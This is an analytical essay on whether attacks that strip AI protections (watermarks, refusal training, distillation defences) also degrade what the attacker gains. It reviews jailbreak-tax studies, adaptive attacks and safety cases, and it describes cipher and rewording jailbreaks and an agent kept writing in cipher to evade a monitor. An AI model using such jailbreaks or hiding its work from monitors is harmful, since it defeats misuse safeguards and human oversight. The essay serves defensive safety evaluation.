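# Security arguments that rest on attacks degrading the thing attacked

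## What the argument claims and where it comes from

A degradation argument is a security argument in which someone concedes that an attacker can remove a protection, but claims that removing it also spoils what the attacker wanted, so the attack is not worth making. Developers and researchers now argue this way about many AI systems and their outputs. They claim, for example, that a student who removes the hidden signal marking an essay as AI-written ends up with an essay that reads badly, and that a carefully worded prompt can get a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, but that the answer will be worse.

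The *asset* is what the attacker wants to use, which may be a text, an image, a model or a model's answers. The *protection* is whatever the attacker must remove or get past to use the asset freely. The *loss to the attacker* is how much less the asset is worth to them after the attack than it would be with no protection.

Some clothes shops, for example, fit garments with plastic tags that contain a vial of ink and that staff remove with a special tool. A thief who forces the tag breaks the vial, and the ink ruins the garment for wearing or selling. The garment is the asset, the tag is the protection and the stain is the loss. *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting* (DiLonardo and Clarke, 1996) studied a large chain of women's clothing stores that had replaced alarm tags with ink tags in four branches with heavy losses. Within a year, the value of missing stock in those branches fell by about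 42%, from $191,500 to $111,600. Four stores are a small sample, and missing stock also includes clerical mistakes and theft by staff. After five years of use, the tags seemed to work slightly less well, possibly because shoplifters had got better at defeating them. Whether forcing a tag ruins the garment depends partly on the thief's tools, which can improve.

### Two other kinds of security claim

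Sidebottom, Thornton and colleagues (2017), in *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft*, reviewed fifty studies of shop tags and found three ways a tag might prevent theft: by making stealing harder, by raising the thief's risk of detection, or by making the stolen item worth less. Half of the studies mentioned detection, and only six mentioned the reduced reward. Computer security has counterparts to all three ways of preventing theft.

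Encryption makes the attack so hard that, in practice, nobody can do it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks and defences, put encryption and watermarking into a single formula, which makes the contrast with a degradation argument easy to see. The attacker holds a protected object x̃, made from an original x, and looks for an operation U that turns it into a new object x′ = U(x̃). The attacker wants the best possible chance that the protection is gone, within two limits:

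S(x′, x) ≥ τ  and  C(U) ≤ B

S measures how similar the result is to the original, and τ is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. C is the amount of resources the operation uses, and B is the most the attacker can use. Relying on encryption means claiming that no operation within that limit recovers the original without the key. Someone who makes a degradation argument instead accepts that operations within the limit can remove the protection, but claims that every operation that does so leaves S below τ.

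The argument depends heavily on τ, which varies with what a particular attacker will tolerate. It also depends on S, which measures similarity to the original, and that may be the wrong thing to measure. A student with a watermarked essay doesn't need a faithful copy. As Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Watermarks in the Sand*, any other essay that would get the same grade will do.

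A defender who relies on monitoring grants that the attack may work and leave the asset undamaged, but claims that somebody will notice and act. Alarm tags work this way, and their weak point is the response. In one study that Sidebottom and colleagues reviewed, staff responded to only 18% of about 4,000 alarms. A degradation argument doesn't depend on anyone watching, which is much of its appeal in AI, where the defender often no longer controls the asset. Once a company has published a model for download, or an artist has posted a picture, they may have no way to detect an attack on it.

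### Watermarks in the 1990s

The argument took its technical form in digital watermarking. A watermark is a signal hidden in content that a detector can find later. Record companies and film studios wanted watermarks to help them trace and prove illegal copying. The simplest schemes hid the mark in the least significant digits of a sound or picture file, where no one would hear or see it. A pirate could therefore wipe those digits without noticeably harming the sound or picture.

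Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996), in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia*, and again in a longer journal article of 1997, turned this around. They put the mark in the parts of the signal that matter most to perception. For an image, the method first rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, and picks out the thousand strongest, which carry most of what a viewer sees. It then changes the strength v of each one slightly:

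v′ = v(1 + αx)

Here x is a secret random number, different for each pattern, and α is small (0.1 in their suggested setting) so that the picture looks the same. To check a suspect copy, the owner extracts the numbers from it and computes how closely they match the secret ones. An unmarked picture scores near zero. A pirate who does not know the secret numbers has to disturb all the strong patterns enough to make the mark undetectable, which damages the picture. Cox and colleagues reported that their mark survived common distortions such as compression, resampling and cropping.

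The record industry soon wrote the same idea into its specifications. In June 1997 its international federation, the IFPI, asked for proposals for an audio mark that nobody could remove "without sufficient degradation of the sound quality as to render it unusable".

Within a year, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998) answered the argument in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*. They wrote a program that stretched, shifted and rotated a picture by amounts too small to notice, about what printing and rescanning it would do. Most of the marking systems then on the market failed against it. They also marked a photograph of a Cambridge chapel with the Cox method at its suggested settings. The distortion left the chapel looking the same but lowered the detector's score from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the level that counts as a detection.

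Cox and colleagues were right that a pirate could not hide the mark with noise without harming the picture, but their reasoning did not cover small shifts in position. The new distortions left the strong patterns at nearly full strength and moved them slightly, so the detector looked for each one in the wrong place. Petitcolas and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in sound, where simple marks of this family withstand noise and changes in loudness well but fail when the timing shifts.

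The first version of the attackers' program used a crude method to recompute the pixels, which blurred the pictures so much that, by their own account, one could dispute whether the removal counted. They switched to a better method and the blur went away. This bears on every later case. Before that change, a defender could have correctly measured a real loss of quality and still been wrong about the watermark, because the loss came from the attackers' software.

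The evidence was limited, because the researchers tested the Cox method on a single photograph and judged quality by eye. Running the program several times in a row visibly damaged the picture. They thought defenders might do better by learning to recognise marks after distortion. An owner who still has the original picture can also try to realign the copy with it before looking for the mark. But the researchers expected to be able to invent a new distortion for whatever scheme came next, and they left open whether any scheme could resist an attack designed for it.

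### Language models and their training

Most of the current cases involve language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program writes by picking one of these words or fragments, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, which are often billions of numbers. *Training* sets the weights by running through an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusting them so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities.

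*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to teach *refusal*, which means declining a request. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets such a model to answer a request it would otherwise decline. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions, usually with known answers, and a model's score is typically the share it gets right.

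Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used all of these in one experiment. Because mathematics is much easier to grade than instructions for a weapon, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics as if it were dangerous. It then refused 95.5% of the problems in a benchmark of school arithmetic. They jailbroke it and compared how often its answers were correct with how often they had been before the fine-tuning.

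### Where the argument appears now

In that experiment, the asset is the model's answers and the protection is its training to refuse. A jailbroken model answers, but supposedly makes more mistakes. If that also held for dangerous subjects, a jailbreak would be less of a threat than its success rate suggests.

With watermarked text, the asset is a piece of writing, such as an essay that a student wants to hand in. The protection is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, and the supposed loss is the quality of the writing. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark "strong" only if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly reducing that quality.

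Before posting their pictures, artists and ordinary people can add a protective perturbation, a small and usually invisible change that keeps AI systems from properly imitating, editing or learning from the image. The picture is the asset and the perturbation is the protection. Cleaning the picture to remove the perturbation is supposed to also remove the style or face the attacker wanted. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, add that the defender gets only one try, because nobody can go back and protect a picture that others have already copied and cleaned.

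An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an input so that a model makes a mistake. Suppose someone uses one to get a banned picture past an automatic filter. The picture is the asset and the filter is the protection. Any change large enough to fool the filter is supposedly also large enough to see, so the attack would damage the picture.

Some companies release open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download and alter. The asset is then the whole model, and the protection is refusal training or training meant to remove particular dangerous knowledge. An attacker can fine-tune the refusals away or edit the weights directly. According to the argument, the attacker loses some of the model's general capability by doing so.

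Other researchers build in the damage deliberately, by training a model so that tampering with its weights wrecks its abilities. This approach is the most similar to the ink tag. The asset is again the model, the protection is its safety training, and the supposed loss is its abilities.

The last case is copying a model through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The asset is the teacher's ability, which its owner protects by keeping the weights private and showing only the outputs. The supposed loss is that the student ends up well short of the teacher. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) try to widen this gap by altering the outputs so that a student trained on them learns less.

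### The attacker's loss and the user's loss

A protection can cause a loss both for an attacker who removes it and for all the users who leave it in place. Users may hear a watermark as hiss in a recording, for example, or find that a chatbot turns down harmless questions. A defender wants the attacker's loss to be large and the users' loss to be small, and measuring one gives no evidence about the other.

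The IFPI's 1997 list of requirements began with the rule that marking should not affect the sound quality, which limits the loss to listeners. The rule that removing the mark should ruin the sound was a separate item. DiLonardo and Clarke also looked at the effect of ink tags on customers, and reported no sign that the tags had put them off buying.

In AI the two are easier to confuse, because both show up as a drop in a benchmark score and both are called taxes. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when a jailbreak makes it answer, and this loss falls on the attacker. The *alignment tax* is the ability that a model loses because its developers trained it to behave safely, and this loss affects every user in everyday use. An attacker who jailbreaks the model also gets the weaker version, so an alignment tax could be mistaken for a jailbreak tax in the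 results. Nikolić and colleagues ruled this out for their models because the best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, so the ability must still have been there. They also set aside the performance that a model loses to some jailbreak defences, which is another loss for users.

Savani and colleagues plotted the teacher's loss of accuracy against the student's. A crude way to make a teacher's outputs less useful for copying is to make it choose its words more randomly, but this also makes its answers worse. With this method, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student became less accurate than it was before any copying. Their own method steers the teacher towards plausible words that mislead a model trained on them, and the teacher could still score 70% when the student reached the same point. The student's score alone would not distinguish the two methods.

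## How to state the claim so that it can be tested

The claim "removing the protection ruins the asset" is too vague to refute. If someone removes a watermark and the essay still reads well, a defender can reply that a better judge would see the damage, or that few attackers are that skilled. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) urged researchers who defend image classifiers to make specific, testable claims. Their example of a complete claim states the model's accuracy under attack (90%), how far the attacker may alter each image, and what the attacker knows about the model. Anyone who pushes the accuracy below 90% within those limits refutes the claim.

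A degradation argument needs six details of this kind. An invented company that sells access to a chatbot might fill them in as follows.

| Detail | The company's version |
|---|---|
| Asset | The chatbot's answers to questions in advanced biology |
| Protection | Refusal training, and filters that block dangerous questions and answers |
| Attacker's goal | Correct answers to questions that the chatbot normally refuses |
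| Measure of value | The share of 500 test questions that it answers correctly |
| Attacker's resources | $5,000, one month, a customer account and everything public about the safeguards |
| Size of the loss | From 80% correct with no protection to 62% or less after an attack |

The company is wrong if anyone with these resources gets the chatbot to answer 65% of the questions correctly.

A *threat model* states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. A defender can make almost any claim true by assuming a weak enough attacker. Athalye and colleagues thought a convincing threat model should at least allow the attacker to know the target model's design and training method and to send it inputs. They also objected to arbitrary limits on the attacker's computing, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A degradation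 argument can count what the attacker gives up, but only by comparing it with what the attacker stands to gain.

The measure of value is harder to choose. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a field. The share of correct answers on a test measures only accuracy, and a jailbroken model could lose detail while staying accurate, or the reverse.

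### Four conditions

Even if the company has measured its 18-point drop correctly, four more things must be true before it can conclude that the attack isn't worth making.

For the argument to hold, every workable attack has to cause the loss, including attacks that nobody has tried yet. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one way round the defence. The average loss is therefore misleading. If 27 jailbreaks each halve the chatbot's accuracy and one leaves it intact, the average loss is about 48%, but attackers will use the one that causes no loss.

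The attack has to degrade something the attacker wants. A jailbroken chatbot might write clumsily but still get its facts right, which is enough for someone who only needs the facts. Even a test of the right ability can give a misleading measure of the attacker's loss. Suppose the attacker's project needs ten correct answers, and one mistake spoils it. If mistakes are independent, lowering accuracy from 80% to 62% lowers the chance of getting all ten right from about 11% to under 1%. A drop of less than a quarter in the score therefore cuts the chance of success by more than nine tenths. For an attacker who needs only one answer, the chance of success falls by the same proportion as the score.

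The claim also holds only if the attacker can't easily repair the damage. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer could ask again. If the chatbot's mistakes were independent from one try to the next, two tries at 62% would yield at least one correct answer about 86% of the time, better than one try at 80%. Models often repeat their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but a test that stops at the first answer would miss it. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that just deleting repetitive passages from a protected teacher's outputs made the student considerably more accurate.

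Finally, whatever the attacker has left must be worth less than their best alternative, or less than the attack costs. The *best alternative* is the most useful thing the attacker could get without attacking this asset, such as a free model, a textbook or a search engine.

### The best alternative

All four conditions fit into one inequality, which has to hold for every attack a that the attacker can afford:

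V(a) − C(a) < A

V(a) is the asset's value to the attacker after the attack and any repairs, and C(a) is the cost of the attack and repairs, in the same units. A is the value of the attacker's best alternative, minus the cost of getting it. Doing nothing is always possible and costs nothing, so A is never negative. An attack that costs more than it yields therefore satisfies the inequality even if the attacker's only alternative is to do nothing.

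Suppose that test scores are a fair measure of value. The company's model scores 80, the attacked model 62 and the best free model 55. The attacker has lost 18 points out of 80, or 22.5%, but still does 7 points better than with the free model. The loss therefore doesn't deter the attacker unless the attack costs more than those 7 points are worth. If someone then releases a free model that scores 65, the attack becomes pointless, although the company has changed nothing and the loss is still 22.5%.

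The 80 doesn't appear in the inequality and matters only for working out how large the loss has to be to deter an attacker. For a free attack, that loss is 1 − A/80, where A is the free model's score. It is just over 31% when the free model scores 55 and just under 19% when it scores 65. A percentage loss on its own therefore isn't enough to determine whether an attack is worth making. Since free models keep improving, the loss needed to deter an attacker tends to shrink.

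That helps the company's argument more than it helps the public. An attacker who gives up on the company's model and downloads the free one gets a model that scores 65 instead of 62, and is slightly more dangerous as a result. The company can fairly say that attacking its model adds nothing to what was already available, but not that the attacker is worse off.

An attacker's best alternative to a well-defended model may be a rival company's jailbroken model, in which case comparing only with free models would make A too low. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested how well four leading commercial models withstood jailbreaks for help with weapons or cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and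 they found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker whom one company stops could therefore switch to another company's model. The cost can also fall to almost nothing once somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

Reports on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful outputs from a model, rarely measure for comparison what a motivated person could do with conventional tools such as web search, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's safety framework does mention this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its requirement that attackers should be highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools".

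### Attacks designed for the defence

Nobody can test every attack, so the evidence for a degradation argument depends on how hard the testers tried. Security researchers distinguish between a fixed set of known attacks and an *adaptive attack*, which someone designs with knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues add that the defender must specify the defence completely before the attacker starts. If the defender changes it, the test has to begin again.

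Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against adversarial perturbations from papers accepted for a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. The usual way to find such a perturbation was to calculate which small change to an image would most increase the model's error, make that change and repeat. Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making this calculation fail, sometimes unintentionally. The models could still make the same mistakes, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues found other ways to do the calculation, and got past six of the defences completely and one partly. The paper on one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible" and reported an accuracy of 32.8% under the strongest attack tested, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to zero.

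The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who together broke the defence in every scenario, including ones where fixed attacks had always failed.

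These results mostly concern whether an attack gets through, which anyone making a degradation argument already accepts. Adaptive testing matters at least as much for measuring the quality of what the attacker gets. Someone who designs an attack only to get past a protection has no reason to preserve the asset, so any damage may reflect that lack of effort. Petitcolas and colleagues, for example, removed the blur from their pictures by switching to better software. For one of the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues designed the attack to maximise the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. That accuracy exceeded 80%, about what an undefended model achieved. A company that wants to show a loss of quality should therefore reward its testers for good answers as well as for getting past the safeguards.

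Testers also have to combine their results across attacks. Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. For the chatbot, this means counting a question as answered if any jailbreak produced a correct answer. Two jailbreaks that each score 62 might reach 75 together if they fail on different questions. An attacker who can't tell which answer is right won't get all of that gain, so the combined score is a cautious upper estimate for the attacks tested.

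Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power, so an attacker with less might do worse. Even a thorough adaptive test can't prove that a defence works. At most, they write, it can fail to show that the defence is broken. A determined attack that fails is still much better evidence for the defence than a low success rate for attacks that predate it.

### Where the claim belongs in a safety case

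Developers increasingly use a *safety case* to set out their reasons for releasing a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, where the scope is the range of conditions in which the case holds.

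Google DeepMind distinguishes an inability case, which rests on the model lacking a dangerous ability, from a control case, which rests on measures that stop people misusing an ability the model has. Someone who makes a degradation argument applies the reasoning of an inability case to a capable model, claiming that the model will lose the ability when it is attacked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set out five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025). Developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions; describe the safeguards; gather evidence that they work, with help from outsiders; plan regular reassessments; and decide whether all this is enough. A jailbroken chatbot's supposed loss of capability belongs among the assumptions in the first step, because it concerns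 what happens after the safeguards have failed. Reassessment then has to cover the best alternative as well as the company's own model.

Timm and colleagues published a narrower test, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It combines 67 known jailbreak techniques but leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, so passing it would be weak support for a degradation argument. Timm and colleagues state that a model can meet the standard without being secure.

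The fullest worked example is by Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer estimates the yearly risk with the assistant available and subtracts the risk without it, so the best alternative is part of the calculation. Safeguards reduce the risk by costing the attacker time:

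p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker makes, Q is the number they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time they spend evading the safeguards. The function p_pre gives the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post gives the chance with them. Suppose an attacker needs 200 requests at 10 a day, and evasion takes 15 more days. Their chance of success after 35 days is then the same as it would have been after 20 days without safeguards.

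The equation does not account for any loss of quality. In it, a jailbroken answer takes longer to get but is worth as much as any other. To include a degradation argument, the developer would also have to lower the attacker's estimated chance of success, for instance by counting each jailbroken answer as only part of a normal one. That would lower the estimated risk, and the safety case depends on the claim that its estimates are cautious. The developer would therefore need evidence of the smallest loss an attacker could manage, rather than the typical loss.

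An overestimate could also make the developer slow to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, assuming that the assistant would then behave as if it had no safeguards. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, which left enough time for a developer who had promised to act within one month. If the developer assumed that jailbroken answers were worse, it would estimate a longer time and might wrongly think it safe to wait.

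AISI said it expected to update its guidance, but its list of safeguards research, with entries up to September 2026, includes no newer version of the principles or the example safety case. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give more specific advice in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They recommend that safety cases for the most advanced models not rely on jailbreaks making those models meaningfully less capable.

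## Measuring the loss in jailbroken language models

To measure how much a jailbreak damages a chatbot's answers, testers have to grade the jailbroken answers and compare them with the same model's answers without safeguards. Both steps are hard when the questions are dangerous, because only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and few people outside the companies that develop leading models can use them without safeguards.

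### Grading dangerous answers

Researchers often avoided grading the answers by counting a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. One team reported that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), they found that the full answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

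Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, and put the ratings on a scale from 0 (no jailbreak) to 1 (a complete jailbreak). A program that only searches for refusal phrases scored the same answers 0.48 too high on average. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, scored them 0.01 too high. It uses an AI model to rate how specific and convincing each answer is, and gives refusals zero. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on translation attacks. Searching for key phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while an AI grader with StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%.

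A recipe can be specific and convincing and still fail, so *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) puts incorrect answers in a separate category. AI graders also make many mistakes when judging jailbroken answers. Those in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, passed 16.4% of the answers that broke its rules and flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that six graders running on the same AI model differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. Errors of this size could easily hide an 18-point loss like the one the invented company claims, or suggest a loss that isn't there.

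### The missing baseline

Even a perfect grader would only measure the quality of the jailbroken answers. To calculate a loss, testers also need the model's score without safeguards, and companies don't always publish it. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, OpenAI reported dangerous capabilities both with and without safeguards for its o1 model, but had been less open about o3.

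Souly and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers in two experiments where there was no refusal to overcome. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden questions and gave them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to stop refusing. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any drop in its score had to come from the jailbreak. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to answer tended to damage the answers most. The evidence was limited because the first experiment relied on an AI grader and the second used only 171 questions.

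### Making models refuse harmless questions

Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making a model refuse school arithmetic, since the answers are known and the original model serves as the baseline. They also used competition mathematics and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity.

The simplest of the three methods for making models refuse was a system prompt (an instruction the model reads before each conversation) telling the model not to answer questions on the subject. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 99% of the arithmetic problems. Fine-tuning, a sturdier method, produced almost as many refusals.

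Refusals like these might be easier to remove than ones a developer spent months training into a model, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested the safety training of a commercial model. They had GPT-4o rewrite arithmetic problems to be about crime and weapons without changing the numbers. For example, a question about selling watermelons became one about selling poison. They called the resulting set EvilMath, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of its questions.

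The rewriting could have garbled a question or made it confusingly strange. To check, they rewrote each problem again with unicorns and magic potions in place of the crimes, and called this set UnicornMath. They kept an EvilMath question only if the model could solve its unicorn version. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original arithmetic problems but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath ones, so without the check, a tester could have blamed the jailbreak for mistakes that the rewriting caused.

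They then calculated the jailbreak tax:

tax = (B − J) / B

The jailbreak tax is (B − J)/B, where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of the arithmetic right. Suppose that after a jailbreak it answers 800 of 1,000 problems and gets 376 right. J is 376/800, or 47%, so the tax is (93.9 − 47)/93.9, or about 50%. The 200 refusals don't affect the tax, because it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak gets them.

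### From almost no loss to 92%

The eight jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy by very different amounts. Fine-tuning the refusals away barely reduced it, and neither did one attack that worked through the prompt alone. An attack in which a second AI model rewords the question reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92% in relative terms. A loss of that size would lower Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 93.9% to about 7.5%.

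A jailbreak's success rate did not predict the quality of the jailbroken model's answers. Two rewording attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the EvilMath questions, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. The mistakes could also be hard to spot. In one example, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but misapplied some of a smuggler's pay rises and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

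Souly and colleagues had ranked one of these rewording attacks among the most effective they tested. The two results are compatible if the attack produces detailed and persuasive but wrong answers, since such answers would score highly on StrongREJECT.

The attacks that barely reduced the model's capabilities didn't always work. The prompt-based attack among them got answers to fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions in one test, and fine-tuning requires the ability to retrain the model.

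Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether the jailbreak tax depends on the model or the task. For most attacks, the tax was about as high on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion, and it did not clearly rise as the mathematics got harder.

### Smaller losses in more capable models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about capability. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then one of the company's most capable. Most of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking safeguards in real use, including outside researchers whom Anthropic pays to report weaknesses. The test questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology.

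For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question, such as telling the model to reason at length or to criticise its first answer, and recorded the highest accuracy. No single way was best for more than about a fifth of the combinations of model, benchmark and jailbreak, so a tester who used only one would usually have underestimated the accuracy an attacker could get. They also took the best of the ten when measuring the model's normal accuracy.

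Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it ran at maximum thinking, the setting that lets it reason longest before answering. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Relative loss |
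|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 39.5% | 92.4 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 33.0% | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 31.7% | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 30.2% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 31.1% | 97.0 | 73.2 | 24.5% |

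Nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about 3.5% on average. On all five benchmarks, including CloningScenarios, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, did without a jailbreak. Someone whose best alternative was a model like Sonnet 4.5 would therefore still have had a reason to jailbreak Opus 4.6.

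The strongest attack, which was automated, reduced Opus 4.6's performance at maximum thinking by only about 2%. Anthropic protects its more capable models with classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. On 25 harmful biology requests, this attack got past the latest classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. It probably reduces performance so little because it leaves the question unchanged.

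Zhu and colleagues compared 135 versions of the attack on Sonnet 4.5 and found essentially no relationship between how well a version evaded the classifier and how much it reduced accuracy. This result doesn't support a defender's hope that attackers must damage the answers more to get better at evading the classifier.

### Why the loss shrinks

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use a cipher to disguise the question, and the model has to decode it before it can answer. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The loss from jailbreaks that rely on role play or misleading instructions fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then stayed below 10%.

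Jailbreaks that added more text were also associated with larger losses, both among ciphers and among other attacks, but how unusual the text looked made no detectable difference. More thinking appears to help models handle the added text. Opus 4.6 lost about 11.4% on average with its ordinary settings, compared with 7.7% at maximum thinking, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report.

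Lost information may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models. Rewording can drop or change part of a question, and even a more capable model can't recover what is missing. A cipher preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it. The jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested all follow fixed templates, and none uses an AI model to reword the question. Lost information is probably not the whole explanation, because at least one rewording attack still made answers considerably worse even though Nikolić and colleagues had told the rewording model to leave the core of the question alone. The models also differed in age and design. Still, an attacker can choose a jailbreak that keeps the question intact, and for those jailbreaks the trend towards smaller losses in more capable models favours the attacker.

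### Reasoning and longer tasks

The loss was larger on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Reasoning before answering raised normal accuracy by about 25 points on GPQA Diamond but by only one point on WMDP Bio, where a model mostly either knows the answer or doesn't. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak uses capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then accumulate across steps, but they didn't test this. They compared only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

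If errors do build up, the loss should be largest in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as web search. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of jailbroken agents, showed little sign of a loss. It contains 110 harmful tasks, in areas such as fraud and cybercrime, and a harmless counterpart for each. A jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks that it didn't refuse, against 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% against 89.9%. The tasks were fairly easy, the tools were simulated, and the researchers used a single jailbreak template. Since jailbreaks differ so much in how far they degrade a model, a small loss from one of them is compatible with the larger losses that Souly and colleagues found across 37 jailbreaks.

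In a preliminary test in 2026, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not built to refuse requests. Nine jailbreaks reduced its normal score of 58.6% by an average of 40%. The same model had lost only 8% to 15% on the single-question benchmarks.

Part of this loss came from the agent having to hide its work from a monitor. When Zhu and colleagues reused the existing jailbreaks, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor would have caught. They therefore made the agent keep writing in cipher, and it managed this in only about 28% to 77% of its turns. The agents in *AgentHarm* faced no such monitor. A company that relies on the loss in long tasks may also be relying on its monitoring, and would lose part of the benefit if an attacker found a less detectable way to work.

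The 40% loss is also an average. The agent lost only 1.7% under one jailbreak and 75.6% under another. The attack that did almost no damage to single answers did much more to the agent, but Zhu and colleagues attributed this to how they had adapted the attack and expected a determined attacker to adapt it better.

### How far the results reach

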